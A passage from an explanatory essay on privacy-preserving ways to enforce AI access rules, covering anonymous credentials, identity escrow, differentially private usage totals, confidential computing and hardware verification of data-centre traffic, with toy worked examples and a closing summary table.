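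The company doesn't even learn that she is French, because every permitted nationality gives the same answer. The issuer doesn't learn which companies she deals with. Even if the two compared files, they could not match her account to her passport, because the phone never sends the signature itself and computes a new proof each time.

A toy example shows how someone can prove they know a secret without revealing it. In this arithmetic, only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The phone's secret is x = 7. It calculates 2⁷ = 128 and publishes the remainder, y = 13.

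- The phone picks a random number, r = 4, and sends t = 2⁴ = 16.
- The company replies with a random challenge, c = 3.
- The phone sends s = r + c·x = 4 + 21 = 25. The powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps here, so 25 counts as 3.
- The company checks that 2ˢ equals t·yᶜ. On the left, 2³ = 8. On the right, 16 × 13³ = 35,152, which also leaves 8.

A phone without x can prepare the right answer to only one challenge, so it would succeed one time in eleven here and almost never with the huge numbers real systems use. The company can't work out x from s, because the random r hides it. A real credential proof also hides y, and applies similar arithmetic to the fields the issuer signed.

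If users had obtained credentials like these before the order arrived, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving Americans on 12 June without compiling a record of their nationalities. An intermediary could also pass on the proof, so the maker of the pharmacist's app would not have to reveal which hospital she works for.

A dual national could still show the issuer the more convenient passport. The AI company may also still have the pharmacist's email address, payment card and prompts. The credential only lets her comply with a new access rule without giving the company her passport as well.

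The mathematics behind anonymous credentials is old, but few people have used it. Since 2010, German identity cards have been able to use a simpler method to confirm an age without revealing a birth date. In 2025 Google released software for zero-knowledge proofs of age. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. In 2024 a group of cryptographers complained that the signatures planned for these wallets would let companies link a user's visits. No AI company appears to accept an anonymous credential as proof of nationality.

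### Cancelled and borrowed credentials

Suppose the authorities add a man to the restricted list a month after he gets his credential. The issuer could publish the serial numbers of cancelled credentials, but then every user would have to show a serial number, which companies could use to track them. Credentials that expire weekly would avoid the tracking, but the man would keep his access for up to a week, and everyone else's phone would have to fetch a new credential every week.

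A cryptographic accumulator is faster. The issuer gives each valid credential its own prime number and combines all of them into one published value. If the credentials are numbered 3, 5 and 7, the value is A = g³ˣ⁵ˣ⁷, where g is a public number and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a number too large for anyone to factor. The pharmacist has number 5, and her phone stores w = g³ˣ⁷. Raising w to the fifth power gives A, and the phone can prove in zero knowledge that it holds such a pair of numbers. To cancel number 7, the issuer publishes g³ˣ⁵ instead. The pharmacist's phone updates w to g³, but the man who holds number 7 can no longer compute a value that fits. The issuer still has to know which number belongs to whom.

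An AI company also needs a way to ban people, which is difficult if every proof looks new. The phone can compute a pseudonym from its secret number and the company's name, so the pseudonym stays the same at that company and differs everywhere else. If issuers give each person only one credential, the company can limit each person to one account without storing facial data.

None of this stops the pharmacist from lending her credential to a barred friend. Phone makers can lock the secret number into a chip so she can't copy it, and require a face scan before each proof so she has to be present. But if the company asks for a proof only at sign-up, she only has to help her friend once, which takes a minute. Daily proofs and a limit on use per pseudonym make it harder to lend one credential to a hundred people. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya suggested tying all of a person's credentials together,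 so that anyone who lends one has to lend them all. That would deter most people, though perhaps not someone who is helping a close friend or needs the money.

### A name that only a court can open

Identity escrow, which Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank described in 1998, makes it possible to recover the name. The pharmacist's phone encrypts her name with the public key of an escrow holder and sends it to the AI company, along with the proof that she may use the model and a further proof that the encrypted name matches the one in her credential. The company stores the encrypted name but can't read it. If investigators persuade a judge that somebody used the account to plan a poisoning, the judge can order the escrow holder to decrypt that one name.

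A single escrow holder would be a tempting target for thieves and governments, so splitting the key among several holders is safer. For example, the key could be 5, the height at which the line y = 5 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. A court gets the point (1, 8), a data protection authority gets (2, 11) and a bar association gets (3, 14). Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. One point alone doesn't reveal it, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers.

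Users still have to trust that no two of the three holders will conspire, and a thief who stole two points could open every name. Users also have to trust future legislatures, because a parliament that introduced escrow for terrorism could later extend it to copyright, and the cryptography would not prevent this. A reverse prompt warrant could open many names at once, so the law should require evidence against each account, and the holders should publish how many names they open.

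In 1993 the US government proposed an escrow system called the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while two federal agencies held the keys. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could disable the escrow and keep the encryption, and the project soon failed. A leak of escrowed names would do less harm than a leak of keys to everyone's calls. But an AI company may store a user's prompts next to the encrypted name, so anyone who decrypted the name would learn who wrote them. No government or AI company appears to use identity escrow for access to models.

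### Totals instead of individual records

Officials often need only overall trends, such as whether questions about pathogens are becoming more common, not information about any particular user. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that can identify such trends across many conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. Claude then describes each group without private details, and the system drops groups that are too small and descriptions that might identify someone. Staff might see that 4,000 conversations concerned hospital supplies, but not any individual pharmacist's question.

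Clio can find things that nobody thought to look for. For instance, it found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. For safety work like this, Anthropic let a small number of staff trace groups of conversations back to accounts. The privacy of an aggregate report therefore depends partly on whether the company allows such tracing.

Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, which reports the kinds of work people use Claude for. In a 2025 study of ChatGPT, OpenAI and outside economists combined usage data with users' occupations in a "clean room", a restricted database that gave no results for groups of fewer than 100 people. Someone can get around a minimum group size by comparing two reports. In this invented example, a government requires at least five firms in each group and publishes these figures.

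| Group, November | Firms | Requests flagged for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Water-technology firms in Washington State | 6 | 130 |
| The same, with fewer than 500 employees | 5 | 88 |

Both groups are large enough, but subtracting one row from the other shows that the only firm with 500 or more employees had 42 flagged requests. If that firm is the engineer's employer, competitors in the state can work out that it has been looking hard for security flaws, and its customers may wonder why.

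Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that including or excluding any one firm barely changes the likely results. Google researchers applied it to summaries of chatbot use in a 2025 system called Urania. Suppose no firm can contribute more than 50 flags to a count. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), the standard method moves each count up or down by 50 on average. The two rows might then show 171 and 63. Anyone who subtracts one from the other to find the large firm's count will be off by 75 on average, so the result is useless for that purpose.

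An average error of 50 also makes the count of 130 almost useless. In a national total of 100,000 flags, the same error is only 0.05%. Differential privacy can therefore give a government reliable national figures but not reliable figures for six firms. Repeating a report also weakens the protection, because averaging twelve monthly reports reduces the error by a factor of about 3.5 unless the company adds more noise each time.

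Aggregate reports are the easiest of these designs to require now, since AI companies already produce them. But the government has to trust the company's count. The company chooses the categories, runs the classifier, and has some interest in finding few dangerous requests. An auditor could repeat the count on a sample, but would need access to some of the conversations.

### Sealed computers

Confidential computing lets an outsider run a query on data they aren't allowed to read. A chip encrypts the memory of a running program so that, in principle, even the machine's owner can't read it. Before anyone sends data, the chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This step, called attestation, lets the sender check that the machine is running the program that outside experts reviewed.

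Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the engineer's agent contacted any device in a town's water network. The engineer's employer supplies the agent's log, the town supplies a list of its device addresses, and a sealed program compares them and returns only "yes" or "no". The regulator gets this answer without seeing the employer's code or the engineer's prompt, and the employer doesn't see the town's list.

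Everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who reviewed the program. The regulator also has to trust the log, since a sealed program that receives a false log will return a false answer. The machine's owner could also make an ordinary program look sealed by extracting the keys used for attestation. In October 2025, researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail that did this with a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's memory and its processor. A state should therefore rely on confidential computing only if it trusts whoever controls the building, or has guards there.

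In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that these methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists software updates and appeals among the challenges. Every change to a safety classifier changes its hash, so when a new jailbreak appears, the company has to wait for reviewers or run a program they haven't checked. Appeals are difficult because nobody at the company can see what the customer wrote, so the customer has to hand over the text that the system was protecting.

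### Checking what a data centre runs

Rival states might one day agree, for example, to test powerful models before releasing them widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance without stealing each other's models. Inspectors would have to confirm that a data centre did the work its operator declared, and that no undeclared work took place there or in a hidden data centre.

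Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for a state to get its answers without seeing customers' data: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. States could start on the last three fairly soon. The technical methods can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress, and Ansari likewise finds that the hardware most needed for treaties is the least mature. All six methods are meant for work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so they would not detect someone asking a few questions about a pathogen.

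*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would record everything entering and leaving a computing cluster. It would sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world, compute hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to a foreign inspector. The operator would keep the data. The inspector could later pick some hashes, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a separate secure facility. Software there would check the data without showing them to the inspector.

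The inspector would need to check only a random sample of records. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.999ᵏ. For 3,200 checks, that probability is 96%, regardless of how much traffic the cluster handles.

The two sides would not need a processor that both trust. An optical splitter would copy each signal to the inspector over glass fibre, and the operator could watch the same signal to check that only hashes got out. The device would also have to stop the operator from hiding messages in the timing of the traffic or in the technical fields at the start of each data packet. It would overwrite some of these fields with random numbers that the two sides had generated together. To generate such a number, each side usually commits to a number of its own before seeing the other's, and they combine the two, so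 neither can choose the result.

Hash chains can't show that a company never recorded an event. The device would fix this weakness by giving an outsider a hash of everything that crossed the cluster's boundary. But guards would still have to make sure that no hidden cable or radio link bypassed the device, and the device could not detect a secret data centre. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

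The inspector would never read a prompt, but the operator would have to store all of them for as long as the agreement required. The operator could not offer zero data retention in that data centre, and there would be much more data for thieves to steal and prosecutors to demand. Streamed answers also take up a lot of space, because the format adds about 200 bytes to each token. An answer of 500 tokens takes up about 100 kilobytes, so a billion such answers a day would fill 100 terabytes.

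Even a perfect version would show only what happened in the data centre. Its hashes could prove that the cluster received the pharmacist's question at 10.14 on a Tuesday and answered it. The question came from the app maker's server, so the hashes would not show who wrote it, where that person was or why they asked.

### Which design fits which demand

In the table, "none" marks a demand that no known design can reliably meet.

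| Demand | Least revealing design | What the recipient learns | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this user allowed to use the model? | Anonymous credential | Yes or no | Tested for age checks; apparently unused for access to AI models |
| Does this person have only one account? | Anonymous credential with a pseudonym for each company | A code that is useless elsewhere | Same as above |
| Who was the user, after a crime? | Identity escrow | The credential holder's name, by court order | Long-known cryptography; apparently unused for AI |
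| Where is the user now? | **None**: a person abroad can control a computer in a permitted country | – | – |
| Who owns the customer? | Credential based on a company register | Whether a barred owner holds a majority | Possible, but only as good as the register |
| Which capabilities do people use overall? | Totals with added noise | National figures | AI companies already publish totals, mostly without noise |
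| Is somebody misusing this customer's account? | Alert without content, and a warrant for the customer's log if needed | The type of misuse | Public beta at Anthropic; weak if the customer is the attacker |
| Is the user's purpose legitimate? | **None**: an honest and a dishonest user can send the same request | – | – |
| What did an agent do? | Log held by the customer, hashes held by an auditor, and questions put through a sealed computer | The answer to one question | The parts exist, but a false log gives a false answer |
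| Did a data centre run undeclared work? | Hashes of all its traffic | Whether sampled records match | Design only |
| Has a permission ended? | Credential with an expiry date | Yes or no | Ready |
| Has the company deleted its records? | **None**: nobody can prove that no copy exists | – | – |
| What do people do with open-weight models on their own computers? | **None**: no company stands between the user and the model | – | – |
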